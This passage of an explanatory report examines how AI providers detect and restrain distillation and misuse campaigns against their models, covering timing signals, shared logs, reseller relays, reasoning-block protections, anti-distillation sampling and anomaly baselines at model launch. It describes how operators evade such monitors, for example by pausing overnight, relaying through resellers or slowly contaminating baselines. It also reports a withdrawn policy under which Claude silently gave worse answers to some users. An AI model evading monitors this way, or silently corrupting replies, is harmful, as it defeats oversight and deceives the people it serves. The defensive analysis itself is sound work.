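The first indicator works even for accounts that send few requests. A program that sends 22 requests a day at random times, roughly the pace of the February accounts if they ran for a month, sends about 0.92 an hour. The chance that any given gap between requests lasts at least six hours is e^(−0.92 × 6), or about 0.4%. With 22 gaps a day, one that long would occur roughly once in 11 days, whereas someone who sleeps produces one almost every night. Two or three weeks of timestamps could distinguish a personal subscription from a program that runs around the clock, even though both stay far below the rate limit.

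This indicator is also easy to evade. The operator can set the program to stop for eight hours each night and send the same 22 requests during the day. The indicator is much weaker for an API key than for a subscription, because many legitimate programs run all night.

Paganini warns that a company with many developers could trigger these alarms through heavy but legitimate use. The agencies place more trust in a combination of indicators, but a legitimate start-up whose staff share a subscription and run agents overnight would match at least three of them.

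### What companies can learn from one another

The last row of the table is the strongest argument for sharing logs. The agencies describe systems that automatically redirect requests to another provider when one provider blocks a route. The first provider sees suspicious traffic stop and the second sees new traffic begin, neither of which is remarkable on its own. An analyst with both logs would notice that the new traffic began minutes after the suspicious traffic stopped.

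Companies can make some of these comparisons without exchanging any prompts. Help Net Security lists addresses, domain names, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns as things to share. Anthropic says it already gives technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud platforms and the authorities.

IP addresses that providers share with each other can be misleading. Some distillation campaigns use residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. If every provider blocked an address because one had reported it, a household could lose access to all of them. A reported address is better used to start an investigation than to justify a block, and it goes out of date as soon as the operator changes its network.

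### Resellers and relayed requests

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns than those of February and attributes them to seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's campaign alone accounted for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the February total. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account per day, while the February accounts averaged 667 each in total.

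When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories bought access through the same networks. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against all its accounts together, instead of banning them one at a time. This can stop the operator from learning about a ban while most of its accounts still work, but the accounts can keep collecting outputs until investigators finish.

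Another campaign would probably have escaped any test based on the content of prompts. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Real people had written the requests for their own purposes, so the mix of subjects may have looked like any other group's. Account records and network evidence were more likely to reveal the campaign.

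Logs are even less useful when a laboratory never contacts the provider. SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from vendors, which had obtained them from services that resell or route access to Claude. The users who wrote those prompts were just doing their work, so no pattern in their requests could show that an intermediary would later sell copies of the transcripts.

### Missing text and lost time

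Some investigations begin with a request that a real-time filter has already blocked. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked an entire exchange in which a user asked for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated further because the applicant had links to a military research institute.

Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It sent the researchers' requests through American infrastructure and used a service with zero data retention, so no one could review their content. But the platform's developers had used Claude through other accounts to build it, and investigators learned its purpose from those conversations.

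Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other laboratories and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention terms. An accidental lapse in the operator's secrecy had exposed the platform, but Anthropic still could not see most of the platform's traffic.

Even where a provider stores text, it may not keep it long enough. Anthropic sets a 30-day retention period for its most capable models, so the log never holds more than five steps of an attack that takes one step a week. The provider could keep account links or risk scores for longer, but it could not reread an old prompt that has only now become significant. Sometimes there is no stored text at all. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, used 273 fraudulent accounts in a campaign against Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic was able to count 770,609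 exchanges in one part of it over ten days. If the same requests had gone through Amazon Bedrock, which retains nothing for that model, there would have been no text to examine afterwards.

By the time an investigation ends, the attacker may also have what it wanted. Anthropic could not recover 13 million answers by banning MiniMax's accounts, and the espionage group had already broken into several organisations. Banning accounts later can still prevent further harm, and the provider can warn the victims. A later ban helps much less against distillation, because the copied answers keep their value.

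### The privacy objection

Longer retention would solve some of these problems, and Anthropic argues that a provider needs some stored data to detect misuse in fields such as biology. But the logs mostly contain the private work of people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital or law firm may have a duty to keep its text away from other companies, and stored conversations are a target for thieves.

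Anthropic's findings show how much an investigation can expose. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its separate investigations of distillation found names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords belonging to other AI companies' customers. Many of those people probably did not know that their text had reached Anthropic.

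The distillation investigations also revealed that AI companies were passing on their users' data, apparently without telling those users, which is evidence a privacy advocate might welcome. Discovering this required looking at some of the traffic. Clio-style summaries reduce how much people have to read, but people still need to read some original conversations before accusing a company or banning an account.

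### How a finding becomes a rule

An investigation can also improve real-time checks. After the espionage case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping an early detection system. It later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous actors and extended its probes to cover behaviour that the analysis had linked to high risk. The analysis suggested that the ability to coordinate AI systems now distinguishes dangerous actors better than technical skill does.

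Investigators can turn the simplest findings into signatures. For example, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Once an investigator has noticed such a prompt, a text rule can find every exact copy in the logs and block new ones at the gateway, though the rule may work only until the operator rewrites the prompt. A pattern in behaviour is harder to change, but a classifier that detects it needs examples of harmless customers who behave in similar ways, or it will learn to flag anyone with a large workload.

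The provider also has to test the new rule on a campaign that did not contribute to it. Fomin's experiments with injection detectors showed how easily a classifier can learn to recognise the source of its examples rather than the attack. A distillation classifier trained on Alibaba's traffic could therefore fail to recognise Xiaomi's. The training examples also come only from attackers the provider has caught, so a rule built from them may miss the methods that best avoid detection.

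Attackers learn from the provider's decisions too. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected most of them, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. In principle, Anthropic could have identified the same techniques in its log and blocked them before the campaign began. It does not say how much time passed between the test and the campaign, or whether it noticed the test in time.

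Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards change attackers' behaviour. Zhipu gave up trying to obtain cyber capabilities from Claude Fable after Anthropic's safeguards made the attacks less effective. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because they thought those were less protected. Anthropic has not published a comparable test of its distillation rules, such as the share of a later campaign that the rules blocked. The growth from 16 million exchanges to more than 151 million might mean that the February rules did little to deter attackers, or that Anthropic got better at detecting existing activity.

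## The case for restricting access and outputs

When a provider bans an account used for distillation, the operator keeps the answers it has already collected and can open another account. Supporters of restriction think detection will always miss some new query patterns, so they want providers to make the answers to undetected requests less useful to the operator and to make banned accounts harder to replace.

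Much of this effort protects a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Reasoning is better training data than the answer alone because it shows how the model breaks down a problem and corrects mistakes. Anthropic sends this reasoning to API customers only in encrypted form, in "thinking blocks". The customer's program returns these blocks with its next message so that Claude has the full context.

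### Tying reasoning to one conversation

Even with encryption, distillers could edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal what was in a block. To prevent this, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, tools and standing instructions that produced it, according to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the block and answer without it.

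On several models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or another account in the same organisation, can use it. If any other account sends the block, the API discards the reasoning and continues without it. A ban therefore sets a distiller back further, because they can no longer move the harvested transcripts to a new account and carry on. Anthropic also stops older Claude models, which have weaker safeguards, from reading blocks that newer ones wrote.

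The check on edited conversations covers every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the three Claude 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. But an operator with older accounts can still edit conversations on those four models, which probably makes old accounts more valuable to resellers.

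### Blocks, bans and charges

Other measures take effect only after Anthropic suspects someone. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists bans, usage caps, charges for blocked requests and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The classifier may resemble the two-step screening that Anthropic uses for weapons requests.

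According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic also links accounts by their wording, payment methods and pace. It has banned tens of thousands of them, some less than two hours after a campaign began, but MiniMax's campaign collected millions of answers before Anthropic stopped it.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive. The charge may not deter a well-funded laboratory. At one cent per blocked request, the laboratory that tried 12,000 extraction techniques would have paid at most $120. The charge matters more to an operator who keeps sending millions of blocked requests.

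Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives "early evidence" that these methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same result stated another way. Anthropic also claims a false positive rate below 0.1%.

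All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has audited them. The range is also wide. A 99% cut to Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, while a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic can count only the reasoning taken by distillers it knows about. If some moved to accounts it hasn't found, the figures would leave out what they took there, and the defence would look better than it is. Distillers may also have switched to other providers. Clubic, a French technology site, says Anthropic does not know how long the protections will withstand new techniques.

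OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement from a controlled test. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OpenAI ran the attacks itself, so its test includes every successful attack, unlike Anthropic's count. But even at 0.2%, about 24 of 12,000 attempts would succeed, and a distiller could reuse a successful method until someone noticed.

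### Answers that are worth less in bulk

A distiller can also train a model on final answers, which a provider cannot hide from its customers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, LADS, to make those answers less useful to anyone who collects them through many accounts.

LADS works by controlling the randomness in a model's output. A language model chooses each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt usually gets a different answer each time. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so the same prompt and seed produce the same answer. Normally each request gets its own seed, but LADS gives different accounts matching seeds when they ask about similar things.

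The provider first divides all possible queries into buckets by meaning, usually with embeddings, and keeps the division secret. It then handles each query q in four steps:

1. It finds the query's bucket, i.
2. It adds one to a[i], its count of the queries that this account has sent in that bucket.
3. It computes a seed from the bucket and the count, s = SG(i, a[i]). SG is a secret function that never gives two different pairs the same seed.
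4. A generator with a secret key turns the seed into random noise ε, and the model produces the answer x = G(q, ε).

Suppose 50 accounts each send the same algebra question as their first query in that bucket. Normally they would collect 50 independent solutions. With LADS they all receive the same one, so 49 of the copies add nothing. If a single account asks the question 50 times, its count rises each time, so it still gets 50 independent solutions.

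Diao and colleagues call the method lossless because, seen from any one account, each answer follows the model's normal probabilities and is independent of the others. The guarantee requires only that the generator's output be indistinguishable from true randomness, a standard assumption in cryptography.

### How much LADS slows a distiller

The second guarantee concerns the distiller's model, called the student. Diao and colleagues study its generalisation gap, the difference between its average error on the collected data and its average error on new data. If K accounts send T queries each, the upper bound on this gap normally shrinks in proportion to:

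1/√(KT)

In a simplified version of LADS without prompts, every account receives the same T outputs, so the bound shrinks only as 1/√T. With 50 accounts, the bound is √50 (about seven) times as large as normal, and opening more accounts does not reduce it.

Prompts weaken this guarantee. If the distiller's queries fall into N buckets, the main part of the bound shrinks in proportion to:

1/√(NT)

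LADS therefore helps when N is much smaller than K. Alibaba's campaign used about 3,500 accounts at its peak. If its queries had fallen into 100 buckets, this part of the bound would have been about six times as large as normal. If they had fallen into 5,000 buckets, the theorem would guarantee no benefit.

The full bound also has a term that grows with the variety of queries inside each bucket. The proof assumes that a small change in a query causes only a small change in the answer. This is doubtful for text, where changing one word can produce a quite different reply. The actual error may also be lower than the upper bound, although Diao and colleagues argue that bounds of this type are close to the true worst case.

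The LADS experiments distilled a large Qwen model into three small ones. For each training question, the large model wrote nine rephrasings and answered all ten versions. Questions in the same bucket shared a seed only 70% of the time, to imitate a provider that sorts queries imperfectly.

| Test | Student | Score before distillation | After normal sampling | After LADS | Share of the gain kept |
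|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

LADS reduced every gain, but the students still learned more than half of what they would have learned without it. The tests used 7,500 buckets for each set of mathematics questions and 20,000 for programming. If a campaign's queries covered most of these buckets, the theorem would guarantee a benefit only against a distiller with far more accounts than buckets. The drop in scores is therefore separate evidence and does not confirm the theorem.

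In an experiment with images, the method depended heavily on accurate sorting and strong coupling. Diao and colleagues spread a million queries over 50 accounts and measured the distance between the student's images and real ones, where lower is better. The distance rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when the provider sorted every query correctly and accounts shared all their noise. It rose only to 9.2 when the provider sorted 70% of queries correctly and accounts shared 70% of their noise.

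None of these tests included a distiller who had worked out the buckets and adapted to them. The tests also ended once the student finished learning from the answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that look effective at that point fail after the attacker trains the student further.

### Who gets an account

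An attacker with N accounts gets N times the rate limit, so a provider can reduce the attacker's total by making accounts harder to open. It might require a verified phone number, an identity document or proof that a business exists. At $1 each, 24,000 fraudulent accounts would cost $24,000. If a check raised the cost to $100 each, they would cost $2.4 million, and the attacker would have to pay again after every mass ban.

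There is little evidence on how well this works. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* lists stronger account verification among the steps Anthropic took after the February campaigns. Alibaba's much larger campaign began in May, so the stronger checks evidently did not keep determined operators out, though they may have made access harder to get.

An identity check also shows only who opened an account. A reseller can pass it honestly and then sell access to anyone. The requests that Moonshot AI relayed came from its own customers. The Tribune mentions one request, linked to China's People's Liberation Army, for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. Checking the customers' identities might have exposed that request, but it would not have shown that Moonshot was saving the answers.

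In a staged release, the provider opens a model's most dangerous functions to a small group before anyone else. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Someone outside the group can't obtain those functions by opening more accounts or rewording a request, as long as the safeguards on the general version hold. The provider also has far fewer users to vet and can ask them what they are doing.

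A staged release gives less protection against a harmful task split into ordinary parts. The general version will still write a login script or compress a folder, so an attacker who needs only such pieces has no reason to seek special access. Distillers can also keep collecting outputs on any task the general version does well.

### Costs to harmless users

Some developers have to rewrite their software because of the limits on reasoning. A program that summarises the older part of a long conversation to save space, or changes the available tools partway through, may now get errors. Anthropic offers replacements for both. In the meantime, developers can let the API drop the affected blocks, but the model may then generate many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

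False positives affect some customers more than others. A researcher who studies how models reason might trigger the classifier daily, while a bakery's chatbot will probably never trigger it. With a false positive rate just under 0.1%, the classifier would block almost 1,000 of every million harmless requests, and the sender may have to pay for some of them.

In November 2026, Shao, a doctoral student in Hong Kong, complained that Anthropic had ended his sessions, moved him from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 and blocked attempts to fine-tune a model. He said he had used an open model to generate training examples, and Claude only to submit jobs and analyse results. A Russian-language report, *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), has a headline about mass blocking of paying users but relies on Shao's account alone.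 Anthropic had not commented, so the reason for the restrictions remains unknown.

Altering outputs can do more damage than refusing a request, because the user may not find out. The American agencies' advisory recommends altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This deprives attackers of the feedback a refusal would give, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects could build a product on bad answers.

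Anthropic introduced something similar in June 2026. Its safeguards made Claude Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and reported that Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

Anthropic had expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even that small a share could severely restrict a few research groups. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, nearly a third of their requests would have received worse answers.

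LADS avoids this problem for anyone with one account, but academics who test a model through many accounts would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues recommend giving them a separate route without shared seeds. If 30 students paste in the same essay question from new accounts, LADS could also give them all the same essay.

A large security company seeking an exception or special access can sign a contract and name a responsible person, but a student or a two-person start-up may have no track record to show. New accounts already face the tightest limits, so restrictions fall hardest on newcomers, including honest ones.

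### The part that still needs detection

Bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests all require a detector or an investigator to identify the activity first. OpenAI combines its protections for reasoning with classifiers and investigations. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* describes the use of machine learning and human review to find users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of artificial data.

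The API compares every block with its original context, so the check on edited conversations does not require the provider to suspect a particular request. Staged release does not require judging individual requests either. These measures can stop a query pattern that nobody has recognised, but only if it depends on something the provider has already restricted. For example, someone had to discover that distillers were editing conversations before the provider could add a check for it.

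LADS also works on traffic that no detector has flagged, and it needs to store only counts, not prompts, so it might suit customers with zero-data-retention agreements. But its guarantee depends on T, the number of queries each account sends. A distiller can reduce the gap by sending more queries from each account, and Diao and colleagues rely on the provider to notice the higher rate. In that case, LADS would push the distiller towards heavy use of a few accounts, where rate limits and single-account tests work best.

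## Whether normal traffic can be known when a model is new

Anomaly detection needs a record of normal use, which a new model doesn't have. One of the two main disagreements about API monitoring is whether another record can be used instead. If so, the provider can look for unfamiliar attacks from the first day. Otherwise, it has to rely on other checks until traffic settles down, and attackers may be most active during that time.

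This argument arose earlier in network security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations hardly used anomaly detectors to find intruders, although academics had published many. They answered partly that ordinary network traffic varies a great deal, so unusual traffic is often harmless, and someone has to work out which of a detector's reports matter. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't.

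That warning applies only in part to AI providers. A provider that stores prompts can read them, so a reviewer can see more than the size and timing of a connection. Traffic also tends to be steadier over long periods, which favours tests on large windows. But it is harder to know what traffic is normal during a model launch than during an ordinary week on a network, because a launch gives every customer new things to do at the same time.

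### A launch in numbers

The MMD test scores a window of traffic by its distance from the baseline. The score grows with the square of the share of requests that differ. The example below uses invented figures to show how this affects a launch.

Suppose a provider compares a new model's traffic with its predecessor's. On launch day, 40% of harmless traffic moves to tasks the old model could not do. On another day, an attack makes up 5% of otherwise familiar traffic. Suppose the new tasks and the attack are equally far from the baseline, so a window made up entirely of either would score D.

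- Harmless shift: 0.40² × D = 0.16D
- Attack: 0.05² × D = 0.0025D

The harmless shift scores 64 times higher. In the tests by Liu, Guo and Dong, attacks that made up 25% of a window always raised an alarm, so a harmless shift of 40% at the same distance would always raise one too. The provider could stop these alarms by setting the threshold above 0.16D, but then the test would miss attacks on familiar traffic that made up 40% or less of the window.

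When both happen on the same day, harmless requests make up 95% of the window, and the 40% of them that have moved make up 38% of it. If the attack and the new tasks shift the average in unrelated directions, the score is (0.38² + 0.05²)D, or about 0.147D. That is lower than the score without an attack, because the attack replaces some of the harmless requests that were raising it. If both shift the average in the same direction, as they might when distillers and honest developers try the same coding feature, the score rises to about 0.185D, the same as if 43% of the window were harmless requests that had moved.

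The factor of 64 holds only if new tasks and the attack are equally far from the baseline. New tasks may closely resemble old ones, for example when customers ask for longer programs. The two scores would match only if the new tasks were eight times closer to the baseline than the attack is.

### When attackers help to define normal

The provider could discard the old traffic and build a baseline from the new model's first few days, but the baseline would then include queries from any attacker active in those days.

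In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong mixed attack queries into the supposedly harmless baseline to test the effect. They then recalculated the alarm threshold and reran the MMD test on all fourteen pairs of datasets.

| Attack queries in the baseline | Harmless windows flagged | Recall, 5% hostile | Recall, 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
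| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 5% contamination, the test flagged most harmless windows and almost none of the windows in which 5% of the queries were hostile, so it did worse than chance at telling the two apart. It still flagged every window that contained only hostile queries.

The mathematics of the test explains this pattern. If attack queries make up a fraction c of the baseline and a fraction e of the window, the squared MMD is:

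(e − c)² × D

The test's result depends only on the difference between the attack fraction in the baseline (c) and the attack fraction in the window. When c is 5%, a clean window is as far from the baseline as a 5% attack would be from a clean baseline, and the test flagged these two cases about equally often (62.7% and 59.7%). A window with a 5% attack matches the contaminated baseline, so it scores close to zero. In the bottom row, a window with a 10% attack scores close to zero for the same reason.

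The test therefore detects a change in the attack's share of traffic. A campaign that begins on launch day and keeps a steady share becomes part of the baseline. If the provider later bans it, the drop in attack traffic may set off the alarm.

These figures come from one random seed, and the baseline contained the same kind of attack as the windows. Attacks that make up 5% of a large provider's traffic may also be unusual. A campaign that made up 1.6% of the baseline, as in the earlier example of 16 million exchanges in a billion, would only reduce the apparent size of a 5% attack to 3.4%. But an attack's share of a new model's traffic can be much higher than its share of the provider's total.

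### The campaign that switched within a day

Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Ordinary customers probably move more slowly, since many businesses test a new model before they move existing work to it. Suppose a campaign makes up 1% of a provider's traffic and moves half of its requests on the first day, while other customers move 5% of theirs. For every 100 requests to the provider, the new model gets 0.5 from the campaign and 4.95 from everyone else. The campaign then makes up about 9% of the new model's traffic, nearly twice the level at which the MMD test failed. If the provider already knew half of the campaign's accounts and removed them from the baseline, the remaining accounts would still make up 4.8% of it.

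The switch also helps the provider, because accounts it already suspects keep their history when they move to the new model. Their requests on the first day show what distillers want from that model. The provider can use those requests as examples for a classifier, or as known attacks to test a detector's recall.

A quick switch is weak evidence against an account that nobody already suspected. Even in this example, nine in ten requests to the new model on its first day are harmless, and many come from developers who like to try new models early. Anthropic saw MiniMax's switch because it had already found the campaign. Following known accounts is also less useful when they belong to a reseller.

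### Borrowing a baseline

The previous model's traffic is the most readily available substitute for a new model's own. Much of it is probably still relevant, since an app that summarises invoices will send similar prompts to whichever model it uses. But even if the provider compares each customer's requests with those the same customer sent to the old model, it cannot tell whether new tasks are harmless. The old traffic may also contain attacks.

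Liu and colleagues recommend building the first baseline from trusted traffic and controlling what is added later, but they tested neither measure. Long-standing customers whose businesses the provider has checked are less likely to be distillers, but they are also less varied than the public. If 20% of the public's harmless requests were of a kind that trusted customers never send, and those requests were as far from the baseline as an attack, they would score 16 times as high as an attack making up 5% of traffic. Students and hobbyists would cause most of the false alarms.

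A staged release, in which a small group gets the model first, lets the provider observe some real use before opening access more widely. How well this early traffic predicts public use depends on how the provider picks the group. Security companies testing a model's cyber functions will send many requests that would look alarming from anyone else, so their traffic is a poor guide. A random sample of ordinary customers would be a better one, though it would probably include some distillers. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Khilar tested, across a real launch, a baseline drawn from a predecessor, trusted customers or a staged release.

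### Comparing accounts with their peers

If everyone's behaviour changes at once, the provider can compare accounts with one another instead of relying on what they did last month. The version of Khilar's monitor that withstood padding partly does this. It measures how each account differs from the previous four weeks' traffic, subtracts the average change across all accounts, and looks for a group whose remaining differences point in the same direction. The subtraction would mostly remove the effect of a general move towards coding questions.

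Subtracting the average matters even in ordinary weeks. When Khilar left it in, 8.4% of harmless windows raised an alarm because the monitor picked up movement that all accounts shared. After Khilar removed it and set thresholds from all the earlier weeks, no harmless windows raised an alarm in the same test period. In a final test on 17 weeks not used in the design, the false alarm rate was 1.9%, about twice the target. The monitor caught every campaign that took its prompts from a mathematics dataset, and 50 to 57% of those that mixed in an equal number of natural prompts.

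This is the most promising published result for a model launch, but it has serious limits. The campaigns' accounts made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in the window, a far higher share than a large provider would face. When Khilar reduced this share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low.

The other limit is that customers do not all change in the same way. Subtracting the average removes what all customers have in common, but not what a group of early users share because they are trying the same new feature. In the final test, this version of the monitor still flagged harmless groups that ran the school mathematics problems. It flagged groups of ten accounts every time and groups of three 34% of the time.

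The provider might reduce this problem by comparing customers only with others of the same type, such as coding companies with coding companies and schools with schools. But smaller groups contain less traffic, and a distiller could sign up as whatever type of customer best hides its requests.

### Moving the baseline forward

Normal traffic also changes without a launch. In Khilar's chat logs, the tendency of harmless accounts to move together rose between one period and the next, from 1.14 to 2.22 times the level expected by chance. When Khilar ran the MMD test on whole weeks of this traffic with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it gave false alarms in 11.6% of harmless windows. The rate was 0.3% on Liu and colleagues' randomly sampled windows.

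Frequent recalibration helps with gradual change. In one test with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, thresholds set using early weeks of traffic flagged 18.8% of later harmless windows of 100 accounts. Updating the thresholds and the comparison traffic each week reduced this rate to 3.4%. For windows of 500 accounts, the same updates only reduced the rate from 56.2% to 28.7%.

A launch is a sudden change, so recalibration needs time to catch up. Suppose the provider always compares traffic with the previous four weeks. The launch example then develops as follows, if the 40% harmless shift and the 5% attack both begin on launch day and continue:

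| Week after launch | Share of the baseline collected since launch | Score from the harmless shift | Score from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.16D | 0.0025D |
| 2 | 25% | 0.09D | 0.0014D |
| 3 | 50% | 0.04D | 0.0006D |
| 4 | 75% | 0.01D | 0.0002D |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

By the fifth week, the harmless shift no longer causes alarms, but detection of the attack has fallen at the same rate, so the attack never becomes easier to distinguish. Recalibration prepares the provider for attacks that begin later but does not help expose one that was there from the start.

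An attacker who arrives after the launch can exploit recalibration by building up a campaign slowly. Khilar tested a campaign that grew over the eight weeks the monitor used for calibration. The padding-resistant monitor's recall fell from 98% to 32%, and another version's fell from 80% to 2%. A longer history would not prevent this, because the threshold depends on the highest 1% of past scores, and contaminated windows can set it once they make up more than 1% of the record.

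Khilar also tried keeping an old baseline frozen. In an earlier test, a slow build-up had cut recall from 95% to 12%. The frozen baseline raised it to 44%, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A detector that looked for a growing gap between a frozen baseline and a moving one caught only 3% of these campaigns. A frozen baseline would also work poorly at a launch, because it would keep classifying the new tasks as abnormal.

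### Signals that do not depend on the model

When users switch to a new model, their payment cards stay the same, as do many of the network addresses and technical details that Anthropic used to attribute the February campaigns. These records are a useful starting point at launch, although Anthropic's report gives no error rates for them.

The strength of such a match as evidence can still change. On launch day, thousands of unrelated accounts become active within the same hour. If that lowered the likelihood ratio for synchronised activity from 50 to 5 in the earlier example of linking two accounts, the odds that they share an operator would be 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

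More detailed timing may hold up better. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied only when each request arrived and when its answer finished. A campaign needs a dispatcher, the code that decides which account sends the next request. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending another request. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon takes over. Khilar measures this turn-taking with a ratio:

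R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i, and N is the total for the group. Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. R is about 1 for unrelated accounts. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, N fluctuates very little and R falls to about 0.2.

Other dispatchers use accounts in a fixed order. To detect these, Khilar shifts each account's timeline by a random amount, which breaks any link between accounts, and checks whether the pattern is stronger in the real timelines than in the shifted ones. The comparison uses only the traffic being tested, so a provider could make it on launch day with no earlier record of the model's traffic.

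Timing works best when the provider already knows part of a campaign. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several common dispatchers. The tests included 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service. For AI agents that used a new account for each task, the AUC was 0.5, no better than guessing. The tests did not cover a model launch, and Khilar found that heavy traffic needs its own alarm threshold.

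The same method linked the accounts of a legitimate company that shared work among its own keys, so timing can show that accounts share software but not that anyone is misusing them. An attacker can also escape detection by giving each program its own account. Khilar proves that no timing test can distinguish these accounts from those of honest users who each run one steady job.

The provider can avoid needing a baseline by running an experiment. In Khilar's version, the provider secretly tosses a coin for each request and delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds if it lands heads. If the same program then sends its next request from another account, that request starts late too. Because the provider knows every coin toss, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such a link, however strange the day's traffic is. Khilar estimates that linking accounts would take about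 12 minutes if the attacker waits a random time of up to one second before each request, but 19 hours if the wait is up to 15 seconds. The test would also link a legitimate company's accounts.

### Data that would settle the question

Khilar wants providers to measure how strongly the activity of harmless accounts is correlated in their own logs, and has published a script for this. To find out whether normal traffic can be known when a model is new, a provider would also need logs from the weeks before and after several releases, and would need to remove the attackers that later investigations identified. It could then plant attack campaigns of known size in the logs, some starting on the first day and others building up slowly, and compare the false alarms and recall of each kind of baseline day by day.

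Giving a random half of existing customers early access would help separate the new model's effect on traffic from ordinary changes. The two halves should behave alike on average before the release, so any difference afterwards would show how much harmless use had moved and how far. The launch example used assumed values for both.

Measuring a detector's false alarm rate precisely would take many launches, because windows from the same launch are not independent evidence. If a detector raised no false alarms in ten launches, its true rate per launch could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 launches without a false alarm, so providers would probably have to pool their results.

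## Whether to act in real time or after review

When a provider suspects a customer, it can block the next request immediately or let requests continue while someone investigates. Blocking immediately can prevent harm, but the provider has to decide with little evidence. Investigating first gives the provider more evidence, but by then the customer already has the answers.

Researchers who build detectors disagree about whether to act in real time or after review. Brown and colleagues, who built the monitor that links accounts by their queries, argue that a provider must identify misuse in real time because otherwise the attack succeeds. Liu, Guo and Dong, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, recommend cautious thresholds, human review of enforcement decisions and a clear way to appeal. They probably disagree partly because Brown's group wanted to stop cyberattacks,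 which can do damage in an afternoon, while Liu's group wanted to stop people from copying a model, which takes thousands of answers.

### How often an alarm is right

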